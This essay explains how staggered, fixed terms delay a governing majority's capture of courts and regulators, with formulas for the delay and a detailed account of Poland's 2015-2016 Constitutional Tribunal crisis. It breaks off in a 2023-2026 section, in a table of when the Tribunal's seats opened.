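# Staggered and long fixed terms as a delay to political capture of independent institutions

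## How staggered terms slow a new government

Staggered terms are terms of office that start and end at different times, so that only some seats on a body fall vacant in any year. Many countries use them for constitutional courts, central banks, election commissions and regulatory agencies, usually together with fixed terms, which are set by law and which the appointing government cannot shorten at will. They are meant to slow down an electoral majority, a party or coalition that controls appointments for as long as it keeps winning elections. Such a majority can replace every minister on its first day, but it has to wait for the terms of judges and central bankers to end before it can replace them.

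The practice is old and widespread. According to *Dismantling Independence*, a Partnership for Public Service study of U.S. federal boards and commissions, Congress began creating multi-member bodies with fixed and staggered terms in the 1880s. The Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States (2021), which examined proposals to reform that court, counted at least 27 democracies with term limits for constitutional judges, ranging from five to fifteen years. Germany's constitutional judges, for instance, serve a single twelve-year term.

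### Capture, and the four features that delay it

Capture occurs when a government has placed enough loyal members in a body to decide its rulings. Where a body votes by simple majority, that means 5 members out of 9, or 8 out of 15. The economist Waller (1998) explains why a majority is enough in *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board*. A board that votes will settle on the policy of its median member, the one with as many colleagues on one side as on the other, so whoever picks that member picks the policy. The Presidential Commission notes that presidents often cannot predict how a justice will rule. Counting every appointee as loyal is therefore a simplification, since some won't be.

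Four features of a term should delay capture, and each has a gap that the others have to fill.

Long terms keep vacancies rare, but they do little on their own. If a dozen members serve twelve-year terms that all end on the same day, the government in office that day fills every seat. The Venice Commission (2022), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, advises that judges' terms should not coincide with parliament's, because a ruling party should never be able to choose all the judges.

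Staggering spreads out vacancies, but seats still turn over quickly if terms are short. One American judge proposed five-year terms for the Supreme Court. The law review article *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* (2021) points out that every two-term president would then replace the whole court.

A member serving a non-renewable term cannot be reappointed, and so has no reason to please the government to keep the job. When terms are renewable, a government can win votes from members it never chose if they want to stay. Hermansen and Naurin write that most international courts with renewable terms, including the Court of Justice of the European Union, publish no individual opinions, so that governments cannot tell how a judge voted. A ban on reappointment removes the temptation more directly, but members may still think about their next job. Critics of term limits told the Presidential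 Commission that a judge who wanted a post in government or a law firm might rule accordingly. Supporters propose lifetime pensions and limits on later employment to address this.

Removal protection is a rule that members may be dismissed during their term only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Without it, the other three features depend on the government choosing not to dismiss members. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says that a fixed term by itself "might inhibit, but not prevent" removal, while adding a for-cause rule seems to have inhibited removal more clearly. The service found 33 federal boards and commissions with full-time members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, but only 16 had a for-cause rule in their statutes. The protection also ends with the term, so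 it does little for a member with a year left.

### The arithmetic of delay

Take a body with *n* seats and terms of *T* years, with the end dates evenly spaced. Every seat falls vacant once in *T* years, which makes *n* vacancies in that time, so a seat opens every

*d* = *T*/*n* years.

Suppose a government takes office with no allies on the body and needs *m* seats to control it. The first seat may open on the government's first day, or almost a full interval *d* later if it has just missed a vacancy. The other *m* − 1 seats it needs then open at intervals of *d*. The last seat it needs therefore opens between (*m* − 1)*d* and *md* years after it took office.

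The lower figure is the guaranteed delay, the shortest time in which scheduled vacancies alone would give a new government the seats it needs. The actual delay is the time between a government taking office and gaining control of the body. It can be longer than the guaranteed delay or much shorter.

| Seats (*n*) | Term in years (*T*) | Years between vacancies (*d*) | Seats needed (*m*) | Last needed seat opens after | A body with these numbers |
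|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 0.6 | 8 | 4.2 to 4.8 years | Poland's Constitutional Tribunal |
| 7 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 6 to 8 years | US Federal Reserve Board |
| 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.8 to 4.2 years | US Federal Trade Commission |
| 9 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 8 to 10 years | US Supreme Court under a common reform proposal |

When *n* is odd and a bare majority decides, the two limits on the wait are *T*/2 × (1 − 1/*n*) and *T*/2 × (1 + 1/*n*), or half the term plus or minus half of one interval. Once there are more than a handful of seats, adding more hardly changes the delay. With nine-year terms, going from 7 seats to 15 raises the guaranteed delay only from 3.9 years to 4.2. A much longer delay requires longer terms or a threshold *m* higher than a bare majority.

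A term longer than the government's own therefore does not by itself prevent capture. With seven-year terms on a five-seat body, a president in a four-year first term may fill the third seat after 2.8 years. The guaranteed delay covers a government that lasts *G* years only if terms are at least 2*G* × *n*/(*n* − 1) years. A five-seat body needs ten-year terms to cover four years in office, while a nine-seat body needs nine-year terms to cover four years and eighteen-year terms to cover eight.

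That last result matches the eighteen-year term on which American reformers have converged. *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* calculates how many seats on a nine-member court would be filled in each four-year presidential term: four with nine-year terms, three with twelve-year terms, two with eighteen-year terms and one with thirty-six-year terms. A two-term president would therefore fill six of the nine seats with twelve-year terms and four with eighteen-year terms. The Presidential Commission reports that this difference, together with the prospect of a fight over the court almost every year, led most supporters to choose eighteen. Terms of any practical length can only delay a party that keeps winning, since even with eighteen-year terms, a party that won three presidential elections in a row would fill six of the nine seats.

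All of this assumes that the government can fill each vacancy with whomever it likes, but often it can't. In Waller's model, a board has three members with three-period terms, one seat opens each period, and no one is dismissed or leaves early. One party nominates and the other has to confirm. In the basic version, the nominating party gains nothing by proposing a partisan, so it proposes someone who shares the views of the sitting members, and policy stays the same whoever wins the elections. This result holds only if elections are frequent compared with the terms and government stays permanently divided. Once a single party can both nominate and confirm, policy shifts with elections, although longer terms or a larger board usually dampen the swings. The formula therefore describes the hard case, in which one majority controls the whole appointment process.

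Some constitutions make capture harder by dividing the seats among different appointing bodies. In Italy, the president, the parliament and the highest courts each choose a third of the constitutional judges, according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2024). A party that controls only parliament can therefore never choose more than a third of the judges.

### What breaks the formula

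The guaranteed delay is only as good as the conditions behind it. Seven things can upset them.

- Allies already on the body reduce the number of seats that the government still needs. If it starts with *a* allies whose own terms end late, the guaranteed delay falls to (*m* − *a* − 1)*d*.
- Bunching, which means several terms ending at about the same time, lets one government fill many seats at once. Politicians sometimes create it on purpose: Caruso and Faraguna (2024) describe a strategy in Italy's parliament of waiting until several judges' terms have expired, because a larger package of seats is easier to share out.
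- An early vacancy is a seat that opens before its term ends, through resignation, death or removal, and it hands the government an appointment that the schedule did not contain. Feinstein and Zaring (2024), with data on 684 current and former members of eleven US commissions, found that members other than the chairs increasingly leave early.
- A midnight appointment is an appointment by an outgoing majority shortly before it leaves power, and each one that fills a seat due to open under the next government adds an interval *d* to the delay. The new government may refuse to accept the appointee, in which case the argument is no longer about the calendar but about who lawfully holds the seat.
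- A holdover is a rule that lets a member stay after the term expires until a successor takes office, and it lengthens the delay when the appointing bodies cannot agree on a successor. It also allows a government to keep an expired member whom it likes, simply by nominating nobody.
- Dismissal bypasses the schedule. A government that can remove members at will, or for a cause that no court will examine, has no need to wait for vacancies.
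- A change in the law that sets the terms can cut them short, lower the retirement age or add seats. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán (2026), in *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America*, show that even reforms that give courts more power often open seats, because sitting judges resign or the court grows.

Bunching appointments shortens the delay that staggered terms guarantee. Suppose a court has twelve seats and nine-year terms, and a majority takes seven. If the seats open at even intervals, a new government must wait at least 4.5 years to appoint a majority. If they open four at a time every three years, as on Spain's Constitutional Tribunal, the government needs only two batches, and the second may come three years after it takes office. The wait could also be almost six years, so the average is about the same, but the guaranteed delay is a third shorter.

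Early vacancies can also cause bunching if each successor gets a full term from the day of appointment, because the end dates drift and may cluster after a few resignations. The usual remedy is to tie the term to the seat, so that the successor serves only the remainder. Most independent financial regulators in the United States work this way, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why President Obama Likely Will Nominate a Republican for Two Terms*. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has five members with five-year terms, one term ends every 5 June, regardless of when the Senate confirmed its holder. This preserves the spacing, but the government still has an extra vote for the rest of the vacated term. The Presidential Commission considered stricter options for the Supreme Court, such as leaving the seat empty, requiring a Senate supermajority for the replacement, or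 recalling a justice who has finished a term. An empty seat could leave the court with an even number of members, which makes tied votes possible.

Not all early vacancies happen by chance. *Judicial Tenure and Retirements* (Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola, 2023) sorts judges' departures into natural exits, strategic retirements, formal removals and induced departures, which follow informal pressure. It identifies chief executives as the most common source of threats to judges' tenure. A government that can make a judge's position unbearable can speed up the schedule of vacancies in a way that statutes on term length would not show.

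Holdover rules carry risks in both directions, but the Venice Commission firmly supports them because of what can happen without them. In one European country, parliament took so long to choose new judges that the constitutional court fell below its quorum (the minimum number that must sit) and could not work for more than a year and a half. Even when a court keeps its quorum, empty seats help a government with some allies on the bench, because fewer votes make a majority. Human Rights Action's *Venice Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission repeated its advice in an opinion on Montenegro, calling automatic extension of judges' mandates the only reliable protection against a blockage.

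A change in the law can work fastest of all seven. A government with four allies on a nine-seat court can gain a majority of six out of eleven by adding two seats and filling them with allies. The Presidential Commission therefore assumed that any amendment on term limits would also fix the number of justices, since a legislature free to change that number could undo the schedule. A government can also use term limits themselves to capture a court. The Venice Commission approves of limited terms for constitutional judges, but it objects when a new limit removes sitting judges at once, and asks for a transitional period so that the court changes gradually.

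### Why have long terms at all

The best-known argument comes from economics and is called credible commitment. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election. People know this, so they expect higher prices and set wages to match, and the country gets inflation with little benefit. If the government promises not to do this, people have trouble believing it because the government can break the promise at any time. Handing the decision to someone else makes the promise believable. In *The Politics of Central Bank Appointments*, Ainsley (2017) summarises the standard recommendation, which is to appoint conservative central bankers with political independence and long terms.

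Expertise is a second reason for long, protected terms. Regulators deal with technical questions, and members who serve for years without fear of dismissal can apply what they know. The Congressional Research Service describes this as an assumption behind independent commissions. Feinstein and Zaring conclude that many of the supposed benefits of these commissions no longer fully exist, in part because members leave early.

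The third reason is continuity. When only a few seats change at a time, policy does not shift abruptly after each election. Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, found that long terms for central bankers reduce the effect of electoral surprises on the economy. The argument is much older for courts. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft US constitution in *Federalist* 78, argued that nothing did more for judges' independence than "permanency in office", and opponents of term limits still rely on that passage.

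A serious democratic objection to long terms is that they let past majorities bind present ones. The formula above strengthens this objection because it applies equally to every new government. A party elected to undo a capture must wait at least (*m* − 1)*d* years, as long as a party that wants to capture the court. A January 2024 article on Verfassungsblog points out that a court filled by one side stays one-sided after the politics that produced it have changed.

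Economists describe the same worry as a trade-off. Waller and Walsh found that terms can be too long if society's preferences shift permanently. *Long term appointment of central bankers* (Lindner, 2000) found something similar for boards that follow their median member. Longer terms bring more moderate policy but make the board more likely to lose touch with what voters now want. The US Supreme Court reached a related conclusion on constitutional grounds in June 2026, when it struck down removal protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the Court's reading, officials who wield executive power must answer to the elected president, who must be free to dismiss them.

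Supporters of staggered terms reply that a fixed schedule is democratic, at least compared with life tenure, under which deaths and well-timed retirements decide who gets to appoint. By the Presidential Commission's count, presidents made no appointment to the US Supreme Court in three of the eleven terms between 1977 and 2021, while others made three or more in a single term. The Brennan Center's *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity* (2024) argues that regular vacancies lower the stakes of each appointment and keep a court broadly in line with changing public views. Opponents doubt that the stakes would fall. With two seats guaranteed in every presidential term, they expect candidates to campaign on named judges and the court to look more partisan as a result. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola judge long fixed terms without reappointment to be better for independence,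 where governments respect them.

Whether the delay is too long depends on whether an election result reflects a passing mood or a lasting change, and nobody can be sure at the time. In either case, a new government must stay in power for eight to ten years to appoint a majority of a nine-seat court with staggered eighteen-year terms.

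## Poland 2015 to 2016: the fight over five Constitutional Tribunal seats

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, has fifteen judges with nine-year terms. In October 2015 the Law and Justice party (PiS) won a majority in parliament and faced a Tribunal that its opponents had mostly chosen. If PiS had waited for terms to run out, it would have appointed its eighth judge in December 2019, giving it a majority. Instead, it controlled the Tribunal by December 2016 without dismissing any judges.

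### Long terms with bunched dates

Under Article 194 of the 1997 constitution, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, chooses the Tribunal's judges individually, each for nine years and only once. By statute, a candidate needs an absolute majority of the votes, with at least half of the deputies present. The upper house has no role and the opposition has no veto, so one majority controls every appointment.

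The constitution fixes the number of judges and the length of their terms. Changing either takes two thirds of the Sejm, or 307 of its 460 deputies. PiS had only 235, so it could not pack the court by adding seats or shorten anyone's term as a judge.

In its judgment in case K 34/15, the Constitutional Tribunal (2015) explained that the design was meant to prevent any single majority from choosing all the sitting judges. A nine-year term outlasts two four-year parliaments, so the judges sitting at any one time were chosen by two or sometimes three different Sejms. Judges are also chosen "individually", so each term has its own start and end date.

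The constitution does not require judges' terms to end at different times. Each new judge serves a full nine years, counted from the day the seat falls vacant or from the election if that comes later, so seats that open together tend to open together again nine years later. In late 2006, when PiS last led the government, five seats changed hands within weeks, and all five came up again in late 2015: three on 6 November, one on 2 December and one on 8 December. With evenly spaced terms, a seat would open every 7.2 months, and five vacancies would be spread over more than two years. Instead, all five seats opened within 32 days, and parliament changed during that period.

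### From the June statute to the night-time oaths

Civic Platform, the centrist party that had led the government since 2007, was then working on a new statute for the Tribunal. The Tribunal's own judges had written the first draft, and President Bronisław Komorowski had sent the bill to the Sejm in July 2013. The Constitutional Tribunal's *Komunikat Biura Trybunału Konstytucyjnego z dnia 23 grudnia 2015 r* (2015), a statement from its office, describes two proposals in the bill that might have made appointments less partisan. Legal bodies would have put forward candidates for the Sejm to consider, and active politicians would have had to wait four years before becoming judges. A subcommittee quickly dropped both proposals.

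On 12 May 2015, two days after Komorowski unexpectedly finished second in the first round of the presidential election, a Sejm committee accepted the provision that caused the trouble, a late proposal from deputies to let the sitting Sejm elect two additional judges. They would replace the judges leaving in December, when a new Sejm would be in office.

The proposal became part of Article 137 of the Act of 25 June 2015, but the article also had a respectable purpose. The Act normally required deputies to nominate candidates three months before a term ended. The Constitutional Tribunal's *Komunikat w sprawie wyboru sędziów, nowelizacji ustawy oraz OTK* explains that the deadline for the three November seats would have been 6 August, before the Act took effect on 30 August. A transitional rule was therefore needed. Article 137 gave deputies thirty days from the Act's entry into force, but it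 applied this deadline to every term ending in 2015, including those of the December seats.

The Sejm voted on 8 October, seventeen days before the parliamentary election. It filled all five seats, according to *Current dispute on the Constitutional Court in Poland* (2016), a summary by KIRP, the professional body of Poland's legal advisers. Roman Hauser, Andrzej Jakubecki and Krzysztof Ślebzak were to take the November seats, and Bronisław Sitek and Andrzej Sokala the December ones.

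These were midnight appointments, but the outgoing majority no longer held the presidency, which it needed to complete them. A new judge takes an oath before the president of Poland. Komorowski had lost the run-off to Andrzej Duda, the PiS-backed candidate, who took office on 6 August. Duda declined to swear in any of the five new judges, so when three sitting judges left on 6 November, their seats stayed empty.

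The new Sejm first sat on 12 November, and Beata Szydło's PiS government took office on 16 November. PiS deputies had challenged the June Act before the Tribunal in October, but they withdrew the application after winning the election. On 17 November deputies from the Civic Platform side refiled it, challenging their own party's law, because they wanted a ruling before the new majority acted.

On 19 November the Sejm passed an amendment that reopened nominations for all five seats. The second reading took place less than 24 hours after the first, and the third reading followed on the same day as the second. On 25 November the Sejm adopted resolutions declaring that the October elections had no legal force. It also changed its rules of procedure. On 2 December, three days before the amendment came into force, it used the new rules to elect five judges of its own: Henryk Cioch, Lech Morawski,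 Mariusz Muszyński, Piotr Pszczółkowski and Julia Przyłębska.

Duda swore in four of the new judges during the night before the Tribunal was due to rule on the June Act. He swore in the fifth, Przyłębska, on 9 December, after the last of the five old terms had ended.

### What the Tribunal decided in December 2015

The Tribunal had difficulty assembling a bench. Its president, Andrzej Rzepliński, first assigned the case to the full bench, which required at least nine judges. Twelve judges remained after 6 November, but three withdrew from the case and another's term ended on the eve of the hearing. That left eight, so a bench of five heard the case instead. PiS's supporters called this bench illegal. The Tribunal's office replied that the law required a full bench only for certain kinds of case, and that a judgment has the same force regardless of how many judges give it.

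In its judgment of 3 December (K 34/15), the Constitutional Tribunal held that the right to fill a seat belongs to the Sejm in whose term the seat falls vacant. The old Sejm's term ran until 11 November, so its October elections were valid for the three seats that opened on 6 November, even though it voted a month early. They were invalid for the two seats that opened in December.

In support of the rule, the judges argued that if a Sejm could elect judges for seats opening in the next parliament, it could also elect them for seats opening years later, and a majority could fill the whole court before leaving. The rule therefore preserves the effect of staggered terms, which would give no protection if a majority could fill future vacancies in advance.

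The Tribunal rejected the argument by Civic Platform's defenders that nobody could have known the dates of the new parliament when the Sejm passed the Act. Even if the president had chosen the latest election date the constitution allowed, the old Sejm's term could not have lasted beyond 30 November, so the seats of 2 and 8 December would have belonged to the next Sejm. The Tribunal also did not accept haste as an excuse, because the deputies had had almost two years to work on the bill.

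The other half of K 34/15 concerned the oath. The deputies who brought the case wanted judges to take it before the Sejm, because involving the president gave a second authority some control over the court's membership. The Tribunal ruled that judges could still take the oath before the president, but that the president could not choose whether to hear it. It held that a person whom the Sejm has elected is already a judge, and that the president must hear the oath "forthwith". A short delay might be justified if, for example, the Sejm had never adopted a resolution or the person was legally unable to serve. Doubts about the statute behind the election do not justify a delay, because only the Tribunal can settle them.

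Duda's refusal to swear in Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak was therefore unlawful. But he had also refused to swear in Sitek and Sokala, which left their appointments incomplete, so the Tribunal ended the procedure for both. In 2003 it had found a similar fault in the appointment of a member of the Monetary Policy Council, which sets Poland's interest rates, but that member stayed because the appointment was complete. If a friendlier president had sworn in Sitek and Sokala, they might have kept their seats.

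Six days later, the Constitutional Tribunal (2015) ruled in K 35/15 on the new majority's November amendment. It applied the same rule as in its first ruling and held that the new Sejm could fill the two December seats but not the three November ones, which already had lawfully elected judges. Filling those again would have given a fifteen-member court eighteen judges. The Public Prosecutor-General, who took part in the proceedings, agreed.

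Under the amendment, a judge's term would also begin with the oath, instead of with the vacancy or the election, as was established practice. A president could then postpone a term indefinitely by not arranging a ceremony. Duda's defenders pointed to an earlier case in which a president had held back an oath while others cleared up doubts about the judge. The Tribunal noted that judges elected in 2006 had waited weeks for their oaths without any change to the dates of their terms, and it struck down the new rule.

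K 35/15 also lengthened the delay by keeping Rzepliński in post as head of the Tribunal. The amendment gave the Tribunal's president and vice-president three-year terms, renewable once, and ended the current holders' terms three months after it came into force. The Tribunal accepted fixed terms for these posts in principle but rejected renewal, because a president of Poland who could reward a cooperative head of the court with a second term would have influence over how that person ran it. It also rejected the early ending of the current terms. Without that ruling, Rzepliński's post would have fallen vacant in early March 2016. He stayed until December, when his nine years as a judge ended.

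Legally, the court now consisted of ten undisputed judges, the three validly elected in October, and the two whom the new Sejm had validly elected to the December seats. In practice, the October judges had not taken the oath, so the Tribunal's office reported on 23 December that they were not employees of the court. The five whom Duda had sworn in had offices and salaries but heard no cases. In January 2016 Rzepliński allowed Przyłębska and Pszczółkowski to sit, as holders of the December seats, but not Cioch, Morawski or Muszyński.

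The Tribunal could not annul individual elections. In *Uchwały Sejmu RP w sprawie stwierdzenia braku mocy prawnej uchwał Sejmu RP*, it held that the November resolutions had no binding force and were not legal norms it had power to review. Although the Tribunal could rule on the law, the president still decided who took the oath. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reached the same view of the three disputed seats, ruling in *Xero Flor v Poland* that a Tribunal bench that included Muszyński was not a tribunal established by law.

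### From unpublished judgments to a new president

With twelve working judges, ten of them chosen by earlier Sejms, the Tribunal could still strike down the government's laws. PiS used ordinary statutes to stop it. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *The constitutional crisis in Poland 2015-2016* (2016) lists two amending acts in the new Sejm's first weeks. The act of 22 December 2015 changed how the court worked. It required thirteen judges for a full bench, which would now hear most cases on the constitutionality of statutes. It also required a two-thirds majority for a ruling and made the court take cases in the order they arrived.

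Under that act, the Tribunal needed thirteen judges, but it recognised only twelve. To reach thirteen, either Duda had to swear in one of the October judges, which he would not do, or the Tribunal had to seat one of the three judges whose election it considered unlawful.

The two-thirds rule also lowered the number of loyal judges PiS needed. A high threshold slows down a government that needs a court's approval, but PiS only needed to keep the court from striking down its laws. A ruling against a statute would take nine votes on a bench of thirteen, so five judges could prevent it, and ten votes on a bench of fifteen, so six could. PiS had sworn in five judges by 9 December 2015, and it appointed a sixth in April 2016, when Mirosław Granat's term ended. If the court had seated them all and obeyed the amendment, PiS's judges could have blocked every full-bench ruling within six months of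 the government taking office.

The Tribunal refused to follow the amendment's new rules while it was reviewing them. On 9 March 2016, twelve judges struck the amendment down in K 47/15 (English text in Constitutional Tribunal, 2017). The challengers had relied partly on the constitution's requirement that public institutions work efficiently. The government answered that twelve judges could not give a valid judgment under the amendment, and it did not publish the ruling, although it had published K 35/15 after nine days the previous December. An unconstitutional provision loses its force only when the judgment appears in the official journal, for which the prime minister is responsible.

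A new Tribunal Act in July 2016 softened some of the requirements, but it also tried to make the court assign cases to every judge the president had sworn in. The Tribunal struck down parts of that Act in August, and the government withheld that judgment too. For most of 2016, PiS did not control the court but ignored its most important rulings.

Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. Under the constitution, the president of Poland appoints the head of the Tribunal from candidates proposed by the general assembly of its judges. Judges from earlier Sejms still had a majority in that assembly, so the normal procedure should have protected the post. Three further acts, which Duda signed that same day, bypassed this procedure by allowing him to name an acting head and by defining the assembly as the judges who had taken the oath before the president. That definition included Cioch, Morawski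 and Muszyński but excluded the three October judges, whose oaths Duda had been obliged to hear a year earlier but had not.

TVN24's *A judge overseeing the Constitutional Tribunal's work* reports that Duda made Przyłębska acting head of the Tribunal on 20 December and its president on 21 December. Between the two appointments, she admitted the three disputed judges and convened the assembly. A minority of the judges voted on the candidates, and the assembly never passed the resolution needed to formally present them. Lawyers have contested her appointment since.

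PiS was still one judge short of a majority at that point. It had appointed seven judges, counting Rzepliński's successor and the three in disputed seats, and earlier Sejms had appointed eight. But it had gained the power to manage the court. Most cases go to benches of three or five judges, chosen by the Tribunal's president. The law provides for assignment from an alphabetical list, but a president with any room to depart from it needs only three reliable colleagues to control a five-judge bench.

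The remaining opposition on the Tribunal shrank within weeks. In January 2017 the justice minister, who was also the prosecutor general, challenged the 2010 election of three judges. The Batory Foundation, a Polish civil society organisation, writes that this kept Stanisław Rymar, Piotr Tuleja and Marek Zubik away from cases for almost two years. It says the new leadership also sidelined a fourth judge, vice-president Stanisław Biernat. Andrzej Wróbel resigned in January to return to the Supreme Court. PiS filled his seat in February, which gave it eight appointees out of fifteen.

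The date of the Tribunal's capture depends on the measure used. PiS stopped it from restraining the government in March 2016, took over its leadership in December 2016 and had a numerical majority in February 2017. In a 2019 article, the constitutional lawyer Wojciech Sadurski describes a court that was first paralysed and then became a helper of the government. December 2016 marks that change, because from then on the Tribunal's rulings were useful to PiS and no longer merely harmless. Counted from 16 November 2015, the delay was thirteen months, or fifteen if capture is dated from the majority.

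### When PiS would have reached eight seats

The table below counts the seats PiS could have filled as each judge's term ended, assuming it kept its majority and nobody left early. The middle column follows K 34/15, with three October judges in place. The other two columns assume that all five took office, as Civic Platform intended, or that none did, as PiS wanted.

| Judge leaving | Term due to end | PiS seats if all five October judges sit | PiS seats if three sit (K 34/15) | PiS seats if none sit |
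|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gintowt-Jankowicz, Hermeliński, Kotlinowski | 6 November 2015 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cieślak | 2 December 2015 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Liszcz | 8 December 2015 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Granat | April 2016 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Rzepliński | December 2016 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Biernat | June 2017 | 3 | 5 | **8** |
| Wronkowska-Jaśkiewicz | May 2019 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Rymar, Tuleja, Zubik | December 2019 | 7 | **9** | 12 |
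| Pyziak-Szafnicka | January 2020 | **8** | 10 | 13 |
| Wróbel | March 2020 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Kieres | July 2021 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Under K 34/15, PiS would have gone from six seats to nine in early December 2019, when three terms ended together. It would have passed eight seats four years and about two weeks after the government took office. The date would have been the same even if one of its appointees had proved independent. That possibility is realistic, since Pszczółkowski, for example, dissented from the 2020 ruling that outlawed most abortions.

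If all five October judges had taken their seats, PiS would have filled its eighth seat in January 2020 instead of December 2019. The Sejm elected Małgorzata Pyziak-Szafnicka in January 2011, according to her University of Lodz staff profile, *prof. Małgorzata Pyziak-Szafnicka*, so her nine-year term ended a month after those of Rymar, Tuleja and Zubik. The one-month delay assumes that Andrzej Wróbel would have served a full term. He sat only from 2011 to 2017, according to *Andrzej Wróbel*, an author page from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. If he had still left early, PiS would have filled one more seat and reached its eighth in December 2019.

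Civic Platform gained almost nothing by taking the two December seats. The three November seats, which it was entitled to fill, delayed a PiS majority by about two and a half years, from June 2017 to December 2019. The two December seats added a month at most. Two midnight appointments should have added about fourteen months if terms had been evenly spaced, but three terms ended in December 2019.

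The extra seats would have left PiS with four judges instead of six at the end of its first parliamentary term, and so with less influence on smaller benches. But they would hardly have changed the date on which PiS gained a majority, which was supposedly what the quarrel was about.

Bunched terms also weakened the Tribunal's protection. The actual calendar provided slightly less delay than the 4.2 years that evenly spaced terms would have guaranteed. The Sejm elected in October 2019 first sat on 12 November, and the three seats opened three weeks later. If those terms had ended a month sooner, the Sejm elected in 2015 could have filled a majority of the court. Instead, PiS would have had to win a second election first. It did win in 2019, so it would have gained control of the Tribunal lawfully, about three years later than it actually took control.

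In 2017 and 2018 PiS gave the Sejm the power to choose the judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates Poland's judges, and lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges. If Constitutional Tribunal seats had been filled on the lawful timetable, a Tribunal with a majority chosen by earlier Sejms would have reviewed both changes. The judges' terms delayed capture of the Tribunal for a little over a quarter of the time they should have, and the three lost years covered most of the period when a hostile court would have been most inconvenient for PiS.

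No statute shortened the judges' nine-year terms or changed the number of seats from fifteen, because the constitution protected both. PiS instead changed or exploited the rules on who hears a judge's oath, how many judges must sit on a case, who publishes the judgments and who runs the court. A simple majority or a single official controlled each of these. The only part of the delay that held was the thirteen months until Rzepliński left, and it depended on one person's fixed term.

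### Did the two extra seats cause the crisis?

PiS's supporters blame Civic Platform. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, a strongly partisan defence of PiS from the Center for Fundamental Rights, a Hungarian research institute, traces the crisis to the outgoing majority's attempt to take over the court. This argument has some merit. Civic Platform's deputies wrote the provision shortly before an election they had reason to fear, and the Tribunal found half of their scheme unconstitutional in principle. If all five October judges had taken office, Sejms led by Civic Platform would have chosen fourteen of the fifteen judges. A new majority could fairly complain that such a court did not reflect the alternation in power that staggered terms are meant to preserve.

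Scholars without that loyalty also see the October vote as the start. Chmielarz-Grochal and Sułkowski, in *Appointment of Judges to the Constitutional Tribunal in 2015*, call the appointments the trigger for a deep constitutional crisis. The Tribunal's response also has critics, including Rulka (2017) in *Commentary on the Judgment of the Constitutional Tribunal of 3 December 2015*. Kruk, in *Poland*, notes that the court began in the 1980s under a degree of parliamentary supervision. Until the 1997 constitution, the Sejm could set aside its rulings on statutes by a two-thirds vote. The idea that parliament should have the last word therefore predated PiS.

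The Venice Commission examined the dispute at the government's request, which the foreign minister sent on 23 December 2015, the day after the Sejm passed the act on quorums. Its March opinion (Venice Commission, 2016) considered PiS's arguments that an outgoing majority should by custom leave such elections to its successor, and that the court needed more pluralism. It criticised both majorities for acting unconstitutionally, but did not see the first breach as justifying the second. It called for the Tribunal's judgments to be carried out, which meant swearing in the three October judges and publishing K 47/15. In October 2016 the Commission reviewed the July Act and concluded that parliament and government were still refusing to accept the Tribunal as the final judge of constitutional questions.

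It is harder to say whether PiS would have acted without the provocation, and the best evidence is the order of events. If the two December seats had been its real grievance, PiS could have pursued its existing application to the Tribunal to strike down the June Act, which would have succeeded on that point. Instead, it withdrew the application. The new Sejm then replaced all five judges, not just two, and Duda swore in four of the replacements hours before the ruling. After 3 December, PiS chose to fight for the other three seats, when it could have kept its two lawful ones and accepted the three October judges, leaving Civic Platform with nothing to complain about.

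The seat count suggests why PiS voided all five October elections. Taking only the two invalidly filled seats would have delayed its majority on the Tribunal until December 2019, while voiding all five elections brought it forward to June 2017. The three validly filled seats, to which PiS had no good legal claim, therefore mattered far more to it than the other two. PiS evidently did not want to wait even until June 2017, since the quorum rules and the change in the Tribunal's leadership came well before then.

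PiS's other statements and actions also suggest that it would have moved against the Tribunal even without Civic Platform's last-minute appointments. Its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, said in 2011 that Warsaw would one day have its own Budapest, a reference to Viktor Orbán's Hungary, where the government had just begun to remake the constitutional court. When PiS turned to the Supreme Court and the National Council of the Judiciary in 2017, it had no such appointments to use as an excuse.

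Filling the two extra seats still did harm, because it let Duda treat all five October elections as defective and refuse every oath. If the old Sejm had filled only the three seats that fell vacant during its own term, he would have had to refuse three judges whose election followed the Tribunal's rule exactly. He might have done so anyway, but with a much weaker case to put to the public. Electing the other two gained Civic Platform one month at best and gave its opponents that argument.

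## Poland 2023 to 2026: the same terms against the next government

When Donald Tusk's centrist coalition took office on 13 December 2023, PiS majorities had chosen all fifteen judges on the Constitutional Tribunal. If the judges' terms had been evenly spaced, the coalition would have had to wait at least 4.2 years to fill eight seats, a majority. Its wait was shorter because PiS had filled so many seats in its first two years. But a president allied with PiS refused to hear most of the new judges' oaths.

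### When the seats opened

No term ended until the coalition had been in office for almost a year. The table shows how many seats the coalition could fill from then on, first counting all vacancies and then only those from scheduled expiries.

| Seat opened | Judge leaving | All vacancies | Expiries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Muszyński, Pszczółkowski, Przyłębska | 3 | 3 |
| April 2025 | Jędrzejewski | 4 | 4 |
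| December 2025 | Pawłowicz (retired early) | 5 | 4 |
| December 2025 | Warciński | 6 | 5 |
| June 2026 | Zielonacki | 7 | 6 |
| September 2026 | Piskorski | **8** | 7 |
| January 2027 | Wyrembak | 9 | **8** |

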